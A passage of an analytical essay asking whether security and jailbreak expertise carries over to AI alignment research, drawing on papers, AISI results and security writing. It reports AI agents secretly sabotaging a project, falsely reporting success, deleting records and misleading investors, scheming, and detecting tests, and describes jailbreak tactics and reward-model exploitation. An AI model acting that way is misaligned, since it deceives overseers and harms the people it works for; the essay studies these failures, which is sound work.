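Carlini does not think anyone can do the same for a language model defence. A questioner at his talk suggested that text might be easier to defend than images, since a text model has far fewer possible inputs. Carlini agreed that it might be, but worried that researchers would not be able to tell whether they had succeeded.

He later developed this worry with others in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025). They argue that researchers have moved from problems they could define but not solve to problems they cannot even define. It is clear whether a spam message got past the filter, but a jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Even people judge harm poorly, because a non-expert cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

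Researchers have usually used another language model to make this judgement. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with this. Some of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack may also fool the judge as well as the model, so that a successful attack is counted as a failure. And a defence may use a filter that resembles the judge. In the extreme case, the defence blocks everything that the judge would label unsafe, and so gets a perfect score even if it would miss attacks that the judge cannot detect.

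A model could resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, so a fair test also has to measure how helpful the model remains. This is difficult because people use these models for almost anything. Companies also often change their models without announcing it, and may block an attack soon after someone reports it, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different system.

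Rando and colleagues also point out that the strongest jailbreaks often come from human experts, whereas automated attacks on image models outperform people. The result of a test therefore depends heavily on who the testers were. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. More than 90% of the new attacks succeeded against most of the 12. An employer who had hired people on the strength of the original papers would have relied on results that better attackers could overturn.

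The same data can also give very different impressions. In a public contest in 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents built on 22 leading models to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. One could truthfully say either that the agents resisted about 97% of attacks or that they broke their rules more than 60,000 times. The percentage is much less informative about a determined attacker, who can keep trying, than about someone who tries once and gives up.

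Outsiders can more easily judge how much work it takes to break a system. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for one model, and more than 7 hours for another that came out six months later. An outsider can compare these times because the same institute did both tests. The difference suggests that defences improved, but it doesn't show who was responsible. Several teams may have contributed, since companies now use separate safeguards in addition to the model's own training, such as Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers.

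### Checking an attack and checking a defence

One working attack proves that a system can fail, but a defender can usually report only which attacks have failed so far. The exception is a defence backed by a mathematical proof, which researchers have produced for some narrow image problems.

A report of failed attacks can be weak evidence that a defence is secure. If a defence faces n attacks, each with the same independent probability p of succeeding, its chance of surviving all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of approximately 3/n, which statisticians use as an upper limit on the failure rate. After 1,000 failed attacks, the limit is 0.3%, but at that rate another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attackers are more dangerous than this calculation assumes, because they learn from their failures and look for kinds of attack that the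 testers never tried.

How much an outsider can learn from a defence's average success rate depends on how much harm one failure can do. A spam filter that lets through one spam message in a thousand is excellent, and its users can measure that rate every day. But a single jailbreak may be a disaster if it helps someone make a biological weapon, so the outsider needs to know about rare failures, which an average success rate barely describes.

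Even attacks need some interpretation. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that reviewers judge attack papers far less strictly than defence papers. Reviewers expect a defence to withstand future attacks as well as present ones, and often reject a defence paper because they suspect its tests were inadequate, without evidence of a flaw. But they accept attacks that would be hard to carry out against a real system.

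Eykholt and colleagues examine a 2023 paper about a hospital employee who wants to look at a patient's records without alerting the software that monitors access. If the employee knew every entry in the week's access log, the attack would reach the wanted record 77% of the time and always disguise the other requests it needs. If the employee knew 30% of the log, these rates would fall to 70% and 25%. But 30% of the log is nearly 25,000 entries, and a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know roughly 140 of them. The employee would also need access to the monitoring software. Eykholt and colleagues argue that anyone with that much access could probably bypass the software.

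An outsider could run the code to confirm that the attack in that paper works under its stated assumptions, but would need to know about hospitals and computer systems to judge whether those assumptions are realistic. An attack on a product people use avoids much of this difficulty, which is a good reason to prefer such attacks as evidence of skill.

Still, an outsider can generally trust a record of attacks more than a record of defences. An employer who counts only easily verified successes will tend to hire people who are good at breaking things. That may suit a company that wants its safeguards tested, but it could lead the company to overlook people who are good at building them.

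### When AI agents do the work

Breaking encryption provides some of the clearest results in security. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number, which means finding the two primes that multiply to make it. In 1991 the company RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge. Nobody had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number on the list, until September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260". Anyone with suitable software could confirm the result with a single division.

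It was much harder to establish how Lu had factored the number. Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* reported that Lu credited "good old paper and pencil", possibly as a joke. Another Cognition engineer suggested that the work had taken seven months with computers but without AI. The account of Devin, Cognition's own AI agent, gave a conflicting version. Hall concluded that Lu had apparently not used AI, but kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* credited AI agents and GPUs, the processors on which most AI models run. Everyone could agree that the factoring was correct, but the accounts differed on who or what had done it.

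Sixteen days after Lu set the record, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, broke it. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) says he factored the number "with Claude", Anthropic's AI model, and prints both 135-digit factors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies that around 1,100 GPUs were running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that these machines were idle, but few people have that many idle GPUs. The record before Lu's was RSA-250, which was factored in 2020 and reportedly took several months and thousands of computers.

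Weis was open about using Claude, and he may well have contributed a lot. Someone had to choose the problem, realise that existing software could be adapted, and notice if the work was going wrong. But the two factors would look the same whether he had guided every step or typed one request and waited, so an employer who saw only the factors could not tell how much he knew about factoring.

How much credit belongs to people and how much to AI varies from case to case. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes AI agents that worked with cryptographers to reduce the cost of attacking an older size of RSA key. Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, who created the encrypted chat program Cryptocat, says he saw a result in an unreleased Anthropic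 paper and thinks it came entirely from prompting Claude. If he is right, the result is strong evidence of what Claude can do, and perhaps of the skill of the people who built it, but weak evidence that whoever wrote the prompts understands cryptography.

AI probably weakens attack records as evidence of a person's skill more than it weakens most other records. If a program can recognise success, an agent can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Attacks convince outsiders because success is easy to check, and that also makes attacks a good task for an agent. A record from before AI agents were this capable may therefore be better evidence of a person's own skill than a more impressive record from 2026.

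One could reply that an employer should not care, because alignment researchers use AI agents too, and someone who gets excellent results from agents in security might also get them in alignment. This is reasonable for work that a program can check. Otherwise, the researcher has to notice when an agent's plausible argument is wrong, and a series of successful attacks is little evidence of that ability.

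Theoretical computer scientists are already trying to separate producing a result from understanding it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of their main conferences, and its organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or knowing why they matter. They were also worried about the growing number of submissions. ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes much of the research on adversarial examples and jailbreaks, had received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

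For its 2027 meeting, STOC limits each author to five papers, publishes every submission with its authors' names, and requires all listed authors to be human and take responsibility for the work. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties they overcame. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing, but a human author has to give the talk. Reviewers will ignore production quality, but they may reject a paper purely because the talk is poor. Even with these rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

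An employer could borrow the idea by asking a candidate to explain an attack or defence, what they tried first, and what would make it fail. This would catch someone who had simply accepted whatever an agent produced. It would be worse at showing who had the original idea, since a capable person can learn to explain a proof that an AI system found. A recorded talk also leaves time to rehearse, so a live interview with unexpected questions would be a harder test.

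The video does not solve the outsider's problem, because it takes an expert, such as a STOC reviewer, to tell a good explanation from a fluent but empty one. STOC also keeps the videos private. Outsiders can read the submitted papers and see which ones the conference accepts, but they will have to trust the reviewers' judgement of how well the authors understood their own work.

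## Are resisting attackers and having the right goals the same technical problem?

An AI model can have the goals its makers intended or different ones, and it can resist hostile inputs or yield to them. The table shows the four combinations for an imaginary AI agent that runs experiments for a company. The hostile input is an email from an outsider telling the agent to leak the results.

| | Resists hostile inputs | Yields to hostile inputs |
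|---|---|---|
| Intended goals | Runs the experiments as asked and ignores the email | Runs the experiments as asked until the email tricks it into leaking the results |
| Other goals | Ignores the email, but secretly alters experiments it objects to | Secretly alters experiments it objects to, and leaks the results when the email arrives |

If resisting attackers and having the right goals were the same problem, the top-right and bottom-left cells would be empty, because whatever fixed one fault would fix the other. The bottom-left agent matters most to an outsider who relies on security results, because it passes every security test and the outsider can't tell it apart from the top-left agent.

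### Why they might be the same

*Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, as writing that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", and that every security problem is also an alignment problem. His first reason is that a system that works in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that stay stable under attack. His second is that if a very capable system could fail badly on its own, an adversary will probably make it fail that way first.

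The first reason shows that alignment requires security. If an attacker can rewrite the rewards used to train a model, it hardly matters how well its makers chose them. But a company can protect a reward perfectly and still have picked the wrong one. The second reason is a prediction that would be useful if right, because attackers would then give early warning of alignment failures. It seems most likely to hold for failures that an attacker could profit from and would know how to trigger, and less likely for an agent that waits for a good moment to act on its own goals, because human attackers may not know what it is waiting for.

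The same article reports that Ian Goodfellow, who did early work on adversarial examples, expects that people who can solve security problems will also be able to solve alignment problems. This is a stronger claim than Christiano's, since two problems can always occur together and still need different solutions. Christiano concluded only that researchers in each field should understand the other's goals, and that alignment researchers should not avoid a problem because it sounds like security.

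*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) makes a more detailed comparison between reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its makers wanted, and a weakness in how the internet routes traffic. Networks tell each other which routes they can offer, and a dishonest operator can announce a false route that looks ideal, then divert traffic meant for someone else. Security researchers want to use cryptography to make announcements harder to forge and false ones easier to trace. This remedy works because a route is either genuine or it isn't. To check a model's work in the same way, someone would first have to define what counts as doing it properly.

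### When the overseer is the weak point

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes the most concrete argument that the two problems overlap. Most plans for aligning a powerful model use a second model to help train or check it. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a "reward model" learns to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model then scores the main model's answers, and training adjusts the main model to produce whatever scores highest.

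Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives high scores to some kind of bad answer. Training will tend to find such answers, because they raise the score. Even with no human attacker involved, the training process is searching for inputs that the reward model misjudges, much as an attacker searches for an image that a classifier mislabels.

FAR.AI rated the risk of several approaches by the main model's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. It rated the risk high wherever the helper scores the main model during training. It rated imitation low to medium because the model only copies examples of human behaviour and gains little by fooling anyone, though this method reaches only about human performance. Tools that only audit a finished model were also rated low to medium, but developers may abandon a training run that fails the audit and try again, which gradually selects for models that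 pass.

All this assumes that helpers will have weaknesses. FAR.AI's best evidence that they will comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. The researchers had chosen Go because they expected a program built to beat opponents to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo is also a clear example of the top-right cell, since nothing was wrong with its goal of winning.

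On this argument, many alignment plans need a secure overseer. The argument has much less bearing on the security of the main model, which most jailbreak tests measure. FAR.AI itself thinks that an aligned main system with exploitable weaknesses would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could repair itself. Building a filter that can still judge a chatbot's answers when they are chosen to fool it is close to what these plans require, and closer than teaching a chatbot to refuse disguised requests.

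FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance of solving the robustness problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards and a 35% chance of never solving it. It therefore most favored alignment methods that would tolerate weaknesses in the helper systems. If such methods exist, alignment does not depend on solving this security problem.

### What an attacker cannot cause

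Carlini argues in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that a determined attacker can cause any failure that chance can, because the attacker could use any input that chance might produce.

The logic is sound if the attacker really cannot succeed. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst case for an input x as

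δ\*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x)

Here f is the model, C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, and d measures how far the output moves. Each attack gives a lower limit on δ\*, since the output can move at least as far as that attack moved it. A mathematical proof gives an upper limit. Carlini's argument depends on the upper limit, but testers usually have only the lower one. The gap between the two limits is large even for image models, and Schwinn and colleagues expect it to be larger for language models, which are too big for most methods of proof.

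The argument also depends on C(x) including the situations in which the model would misbehave. That is a reasonable assumption when the worry is an accident, as in Carlini's example of a model that "just happens" to discover how to deceive its user. It is much less reasonable when the system itself is the adversary, because a system with its own goals does not misbehave at random. It could misbehave only on inputs that testers are unable to produce.

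Security researchers know this problem from malware. Analysts often run a suspicious program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer where it can do no harm. Williams-King and colleagues describe how malware checks for signs of a virtual machine, such as an unusually small hard drive, and stays harmless if it finds them. A lot of ransomware written by Russian groups does nothing on a computer with a Russian keyboard. A model could similarly look for an internet connection, today's news or current values from a blockchain to tell whether it is being tested. The two fields clearly share this problem but not all of its solutions, since an analyst can take a malicious program apart and read its instructions, and nobody can yet read a model's goals from its internal numbers with the same confidence.

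Testers must also recognise a failure when they cause one, which gets harder as the system comes to know more than they do. If an AI system designs an experiment with a subtle flaw that favours its own goals, a tester may well read the design and approve it. The tester would then report that the attack had failed when it had succeeded. Carlini's argument is therefore strongest for systems less capable than their testers, and weaker for the more capable systems that alignment researchers worry about most.

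### A model that sabotages its own project

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a system acting as the adversary. The researchers put AI agents into a fictional project at an AI company to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent learned from old messages that it had objected to the project and that the project's leader had overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the file that specified what to remove with a file of zeros. Training then ran for three hours without making any of the intended changes. Gemini reported success and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions.

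Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another 8. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once. The other ten models never acted secretly in 200 runs, although many of them interfered openly.

In one way this supports Carlini, because the researchers found the sabotage as an attacker would, by searching for scenarios that would produce it. But the sabotage was easy to find because Gemini wrote out its plan in a reasoning transcript that they could read.

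The researchers also counted how often each model wrote that it might be in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5, and no model from another company in more than 2. Suspicion made little visible difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's behavior. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are small, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

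Britain's AI Security Institute treats models' ability to tell tests from real use as a central difficulty. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulate an AI research assistant inside a leading AI company to see whether it sabotages safety research, and they separately test whether models can distinguish the simulation from real use. This is less of a problem for jailbreak testers, who can send a chatbot exactly the messages a real attacker would send, than for sabotage testers, who have to imitate a whole workplace.

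### Deciding what to aim at

So far the comparison has assumed that everyone knows what the right goals are. The makers of a spam filter mostly do, because their users label messages as spam or not. The filter succeeds if it keeps giving the same answers when spammers disguise their messages.

Schwinn and colleagues define "adversarial alignment" as an aligned model's ability to keep to its intended objective when someone alters its inputs. This definition takes the objective as given, so a method that keeps a model to its objective under attack will work just as well for a bad objective as for a good one.

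In practice, resistance to attack and having the right goals are hard even to measure separately. Some tests of language models count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models may do it without any attack. A low score could mean that a model is easy to attack, or only that its developer chose different goals for it.

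Jailbreaks fall somewhere between spam and alignment in how clearly the objective is defined, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Carlini explains that attackers instead search for an input that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb." This sometimes works, but a defence that stops it may not stop the model from giving the same instructions after a different opening. Anyone who works seriously on jailbreaks has therefore had to deal with a vague objective, which people who work on spam can mostly avoid. This is one reason for an outsider to give a track record on jailbreaks more weight than one on spam.

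Still, people who disagree about borderline requests can usually agree that a model should refuse to help build a bomb. Alignment also has to cover cases where people disagree about what a good agent would do. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a startup founder who has paid himself $35,000 from the company and wants to hide it from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent misleading notices to 11 investors and deleted the record of the payment. In another, it sent the notices, found stronger evidence of fraud, told the lawyer handling the company's closure, and later warned investors even though the founder had told it to stop.

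Lynch and colleagues call the first kind of failure harmful compliance and the second agentic misalignment. Many people, though, would want the agent to give the warning. A company can't settle this by making GPT-5.5 harder to trick. Fixing one failure could even make the other worse, since a model that follows its user more faithfully will help with more frauds, and a model that acts more readily on its own judgement will override more innocent users.

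### Do models that resist jailbreaks also behave better unprompted?

If the two problems were the same, the models that resist attackers best should also misbehave least on their own. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their safety tests on the other's models, and OpenAI (2025) published its results for six models. Its main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, such as by asking how people did something harmful in the past. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which reason through a problem before they answer, mostly resisted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't, gave in far more often.

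OpenAI also tested for scheming, using 13 scenarios developed with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. In one, an agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that using the tool would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model. This time, whether a model used reasoning didn't predict how well it did. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while o4-mini did poorly, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than with it off.

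So o4-mini was among the best at resisting jailbreaks but among the worst for scheming, which puts it nearer the bottom-left cell than the others. Some of this may be an artefact, because OpenAI developed most of the scenarios by looking for failures in its smaller reasoning models, which include o4-mini. But Anthropic's half of the exercise gave a similar result. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4, and found o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often more worrying than the Claude models.

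Six models are too few to establish a pattern, and larger comparisons can also mislead. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety tests correlated highly with general capability, so two safety scores could rise together only because models were getting more capable. To reduce this problem, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the 2024 data to compare nine tests that were less affected by capability. Three jailbreak tests ranked the models in much the same order. Many of the other tests, which covered behavior such as flattery and unethical choices in text games, were barely correlated with each other.

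Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, come closest to a direct answer. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and adjusted the results for how well each model answered knowledge questions. In the table, 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Test of the model | Correlation with resisting jailbreaks | Correlation with not blackmailing or leaking |
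|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful tasks that a user requests (AgentHarm) | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Ignoring instructions that an attacker has planted in its data (InjecAgent) | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The blackmail and leaking took place in fictional scenarios where nobody asked the model to do either. A model's record of avoiding harmful requests predicted its resistance to jailbreaks well (0.72) but its behaviour in these scenarios hardly at all (0.13). Wang and colleagues warn that the 0.72 partly reflects overlap between the tests, since both score compliance with harmful requests. They also had too few models to rule out a moderate link with misalignment. After they accounted for several models coming from the same developer, the gap between the two figures could have been anything from zero to 1.10.

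The whole set of models does not suggest a strong link between how often a model blackmailed or leaked and how well it avoided harmful tasks, although two models taken alone would. OpenAI's o3-mini blackmailed or leaked in 1% of its decisions and scored 0.77 for avoiding harmful tasks, while Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and scored 0.24.

Even within resistance to attackers, a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score for avoiding harmful tasks, 0.89, and one of the worst for ignoring planted instructions, 0.32. GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.42 and 0.94 on the same measures. Llama's 0.89 may overstate its resistance, because the test also counts a harmful task as avoided when the model tries it and fails, which a small model like this one is more likely to do.

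Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that most current systems fall in the top-right cell. By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. When it later tested whether four Claude models would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research, Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The two findings come from different sets of tests, and AISI advises caution about the sabotage figures because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. But if those figures are roughly right, a model can be easy for an expert to jailbreak and still rarely engage in sabotage.

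### Does improving one improve the other?

Correlations between finished models can't show what would happen if a developer tried to improve one of these properties. OpenAI has run that experiment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) first compares results on a large set of alignment tests across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, though that is more than chance would produce, and a single factor accounted for 28% of the variation. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites a study of 591 language models in which one factor explained 66% of the variation in capability tests. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but good behaviour seems much less like a single trait than ability does.

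They then trained two models with the same amount of computing power, but replaced 5% of one model's training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. This model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users. Harmful instructions also affected it less. When the researchers told both models to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the other's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both improved about equally when told to act as a good adviser, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

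This is the best evidence that the two problems overlap, and it suggests that a developer who gives a model better traits also gets some resistance to attackers. However, an instruction to give bad advice is a mild attack compared with what an expert would try. Refusals on the alignment tests also rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, although the model still did better when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. The main limitation for an outsider who judges alignment researchers by their security work is that Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether training for good traits produces resistance, not whether people who know how to produce resistance also know how to produce good traits.

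*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a second training experiment, which trained models for alignment from the beginning instead of adding it at the end. The method made small models more resistant to most of the strongest jailbreaks. In written dilemmas, early alignment training also led to fewer choices involving deception or the pursuit of power. But the ordinary model did best on corrigibility, which means accepting correction from the people in charge. This is one result on one set of dilemmas. A possible explanation is that a model that strangers cannot talk out of its values may also be harder for its makers to correct, which would be welcome only if they had got those values right the first time.

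## Does skill at security make someone better at alignment research?

Even if resisting attackers and having the right goals are different technical problems, the same people might be good at both, mainly because security work teaches a way of thinking that alignment also needs. The main reason for doubt is that security researchers soon find out when they are wrong, while alignment researchers often don't. People who do brilliant work with quick feedback may therefore do ordinary work without it.

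### Ordinary paranoia and a rarer skill

"Security mindset" is Schneier's term for the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail. He once opened a toy ant farm with a friend and found a card instead of ants. The buyer was supposed to fill in an address and post the card to the company. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

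Yudkowsky divided this habit into an easier and a harder part in two fictional dialogues he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017. In one of them, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional called Coral tells Amber, a philanthropist, that many programmers can imagine an attack and block it, which Coral calls ordinary paranoia. Far fewer, Coral says, distrust their own assumptions enough to redesign the system so that it no longer depends on them.

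In Coral's example, an ordinary paranoid hides a file of users' passwords in a special part of the disk. Amber suggests also encrypting the file and hiding the key somewhere else. Coral replies that the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may find a way to make it do so. Even seven keys in seven places would add little protection, because anyone who has reached the file and the first key can probably read the whole disk.

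A better design stores only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes the password they typed and compares the two hashes. A thief who reads the file doesn't get a password to log in with, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk. Coral would still protect the disk, in case the hash has a flaw.

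Yudkowsky then applies the story's point to alignment. Someone had told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself dangerously fast while its makers slept. He answered that the makers shouldn't have to guess. They could build the system to stop after a certain amount of improvement and wait for a person's approval, which would be safe whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond, as long as the stopping mechanism worked.

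This division makes a security record awkward to use as a test. Working attacks are the easiest part of a record to check, but Coral treats the ability to invent them as a measure of ordinary paranoia. An employer who hires whoever has the best attacks may be selecting for the easier of the two skills. The two people in lc's fingerd story had a working attack in front of them and still chose a narrow fix. A person's designs would be better evidence of the rarer skill, but to judge them, an outsider would have to understand why a design is good, not just know that it has survived so far.

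### Hiring for a skill one lacks

In the sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral says that security mindset seems to be a separate talent from general intelligence and even from programming ability, and that no degree of genius guarantees even ordinary paranoia. If this is true, employers have good reason to look at security records, which would show something that a degree or a list of publications does not.

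Coral argues that the internet would be far more secure if every clever programmer had the talent. But the internet could be insecure for other reasons, such as that nobody gets promoted for preventing an attack. One reader of the dialogues, who had recently taken a computer security course, described joining a company just after a serious data breach. The company had hired expensive consultants but never took one of the most basic steps that would have prevented a repeat. The reader also pointed out that exam marks on the course formed a single hump, rather than the two you might expect if people either have the talent or don't. That is also weak evidence, since an exam may mostly test knowledge. Schneier thinks the mindset is much harder to teach than the subject matter, though he wrote this while praising a university course that was trying to teach it.

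If the talent is separate and rare, employers will also struggle to recognise it, a problem Coral calls Paul Graham's design paradox. People with good taste in design can recognise it in others, but most heads of large companies lack it and so can't tell who has it. Samsung therefore can't simply hire another Steve Jobs. It would end up with someone good at imitating Jobs in front of an executive who couldn't tell the difference.

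Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. When she asks its head, Mr Topaz, whether someone might trick the drones into giving money away, he replies that of course nobody will program them to do that. Coral thinks he is hopeless. She also thinks investors who tried to replace him would choose badly, because they would be impressed by anyone who talked gravely about security and had a long list of forbidden passwords. As evidence, she points to the many websites that require passwords to have capital letters, digits and punctuation. These sites accept "Password1!" and reject a string of four random words that is far harder to guess. Customers and investors still take the rule as a sign of care. The reader who had taken the course explained the rule more charitably, saying that counting types of character is much easier to program than measuring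 how guessable a password is.

Coral suggests a partial solution when she imagines a rival project led by someone whom Schneier vouches for. Investors without security mindset can still tell that Schneier has it, because he has a public record of breaking ciphers, so they can rely on his judgement of other people. An alignment employer could use the same method to find someone who thinks well about security. But Schneier's record does not qualify him to judge whether that person will be good at alignment.

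### Twenty years of breaking and defending software

*Security Mindset*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous elspood, draws on experience of attacking and defending computer systems for a living since 2000. elspood found it hard to cultivate the mindset in most software engineers, as Coral would predict, but one or two "champions" greatly improved a team's chances. elspood also had developers think of at least three ways to abuse every new feature, such as trying to pay −$100 in the hope of a refund, so at least some ordinary paranoia can come from a procedure.

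Every year elspood tested the same organisation's website and reported the same flaw, which let an attacker insert code into a page. The proper repair was to make the site treat whatever users typed as text, never as code. Instead, the staff wrote increasingly complicated filters to catch the previous year's attack, and elspood got round them the next year. Someone who has seen this will probably be suspicious when an alignment researcher removes one bad behaviour at a time. But elspood adds that the software industry needed many examples of the flaw before people understood the right repair, and alignment researchers may not get many examples of the failures they worry about most.

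Some of what elspood learned may not carry over to alignment. After years of trying to eliminate whole classes of flaw, elspood had scalable solutions for only about 80% of the flaws in web applications. These solutions mostly worked by making the mistake impossible, for instance by denying developers direct access to memory. elspood doubts that AI researchers could accept such limits.

In elspood's experience, the best predictor of an organisation's security defects was how strongly its leaders supported security, above all through incentives. One company threatened to fire any developer who marked a defect as closed without fixing it. This makes a defender's record harder to interpret, because an engineer from a company with few defects may be unusually skilled or may have had a boss who insisted on fixing them.

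### Does a training process "think back"?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who is much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, doubts that intuitions from security are a good guide to alignment. He argues that security is hard because attackers adapt. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none, once attackers have studied it. The mathematics of how a model learns does not adapt to the researcher's methods, so a training method that produces good values 99% of the time should go on doing so, and Pope would call that close to a full solution. People do attack finished models with jailbreaks, but those attacks come from users. He accepts that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, and thinks researchers should concentrate on not creating one.

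He also argues that machine learning is strange enough to mislead people who come to it from other fields. For example, researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, while swapping two steps in a cryptographic procedure can ruin it. Yudkowsky once assumed, in an argument with Paul Christiano, that a method for training image generators was too finicky to have worked on the first try, but its inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says it worked within a day. One wrong guess is weak evidence, but it is the kind of mistake you would expect from someone who applies the pessimism of security work to machine learning.

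Another researcher replied that although the training process is not an adversary, the AI that comes out of it might be. Training searches for a program that scores well on whatever the researchers chose to reward. Before choosing a reward, they need to ask whether they want a system that pursues exactly that, and how it could go wrong. In the replying researcher's view, asking these questions is a basic alignment skill and the same skill that security people practise.

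Coral similarly tells Amber that the adversary matters less than the optimisation, meaning any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes. She imagines a program that accepts a kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has about a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being one, and testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. A process that searches for such inputs might find one quickly. FAR.AI has a similar worry about reward models, that training will push a model towards whatever the reward model scores wrongly, even though nobody is attacking.

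Pope and his critic agree that security mindset is appropriate once a misaligned AI exists. They disagree about how easily training produces one. The critic thinks aligned AI is a narrow target that most choices of reward and training data would miss, and Pope thinks the target is much easier to hit. Skill at asking how things break cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how models learn. A security specialist may well be quicker than other people to notice that a reward is badly chosen. But judging how likely a model is to exploit the mistake takes knowledge of machine learning, which the specialist may not have.

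### Credit for bad news

Some people distrust the security mindset because the security profession rewards alarm more than reassurance, as lc complained in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*. Outsiders routinely call companies' security horrific, lc notes, even though online banking works nearly all the time.

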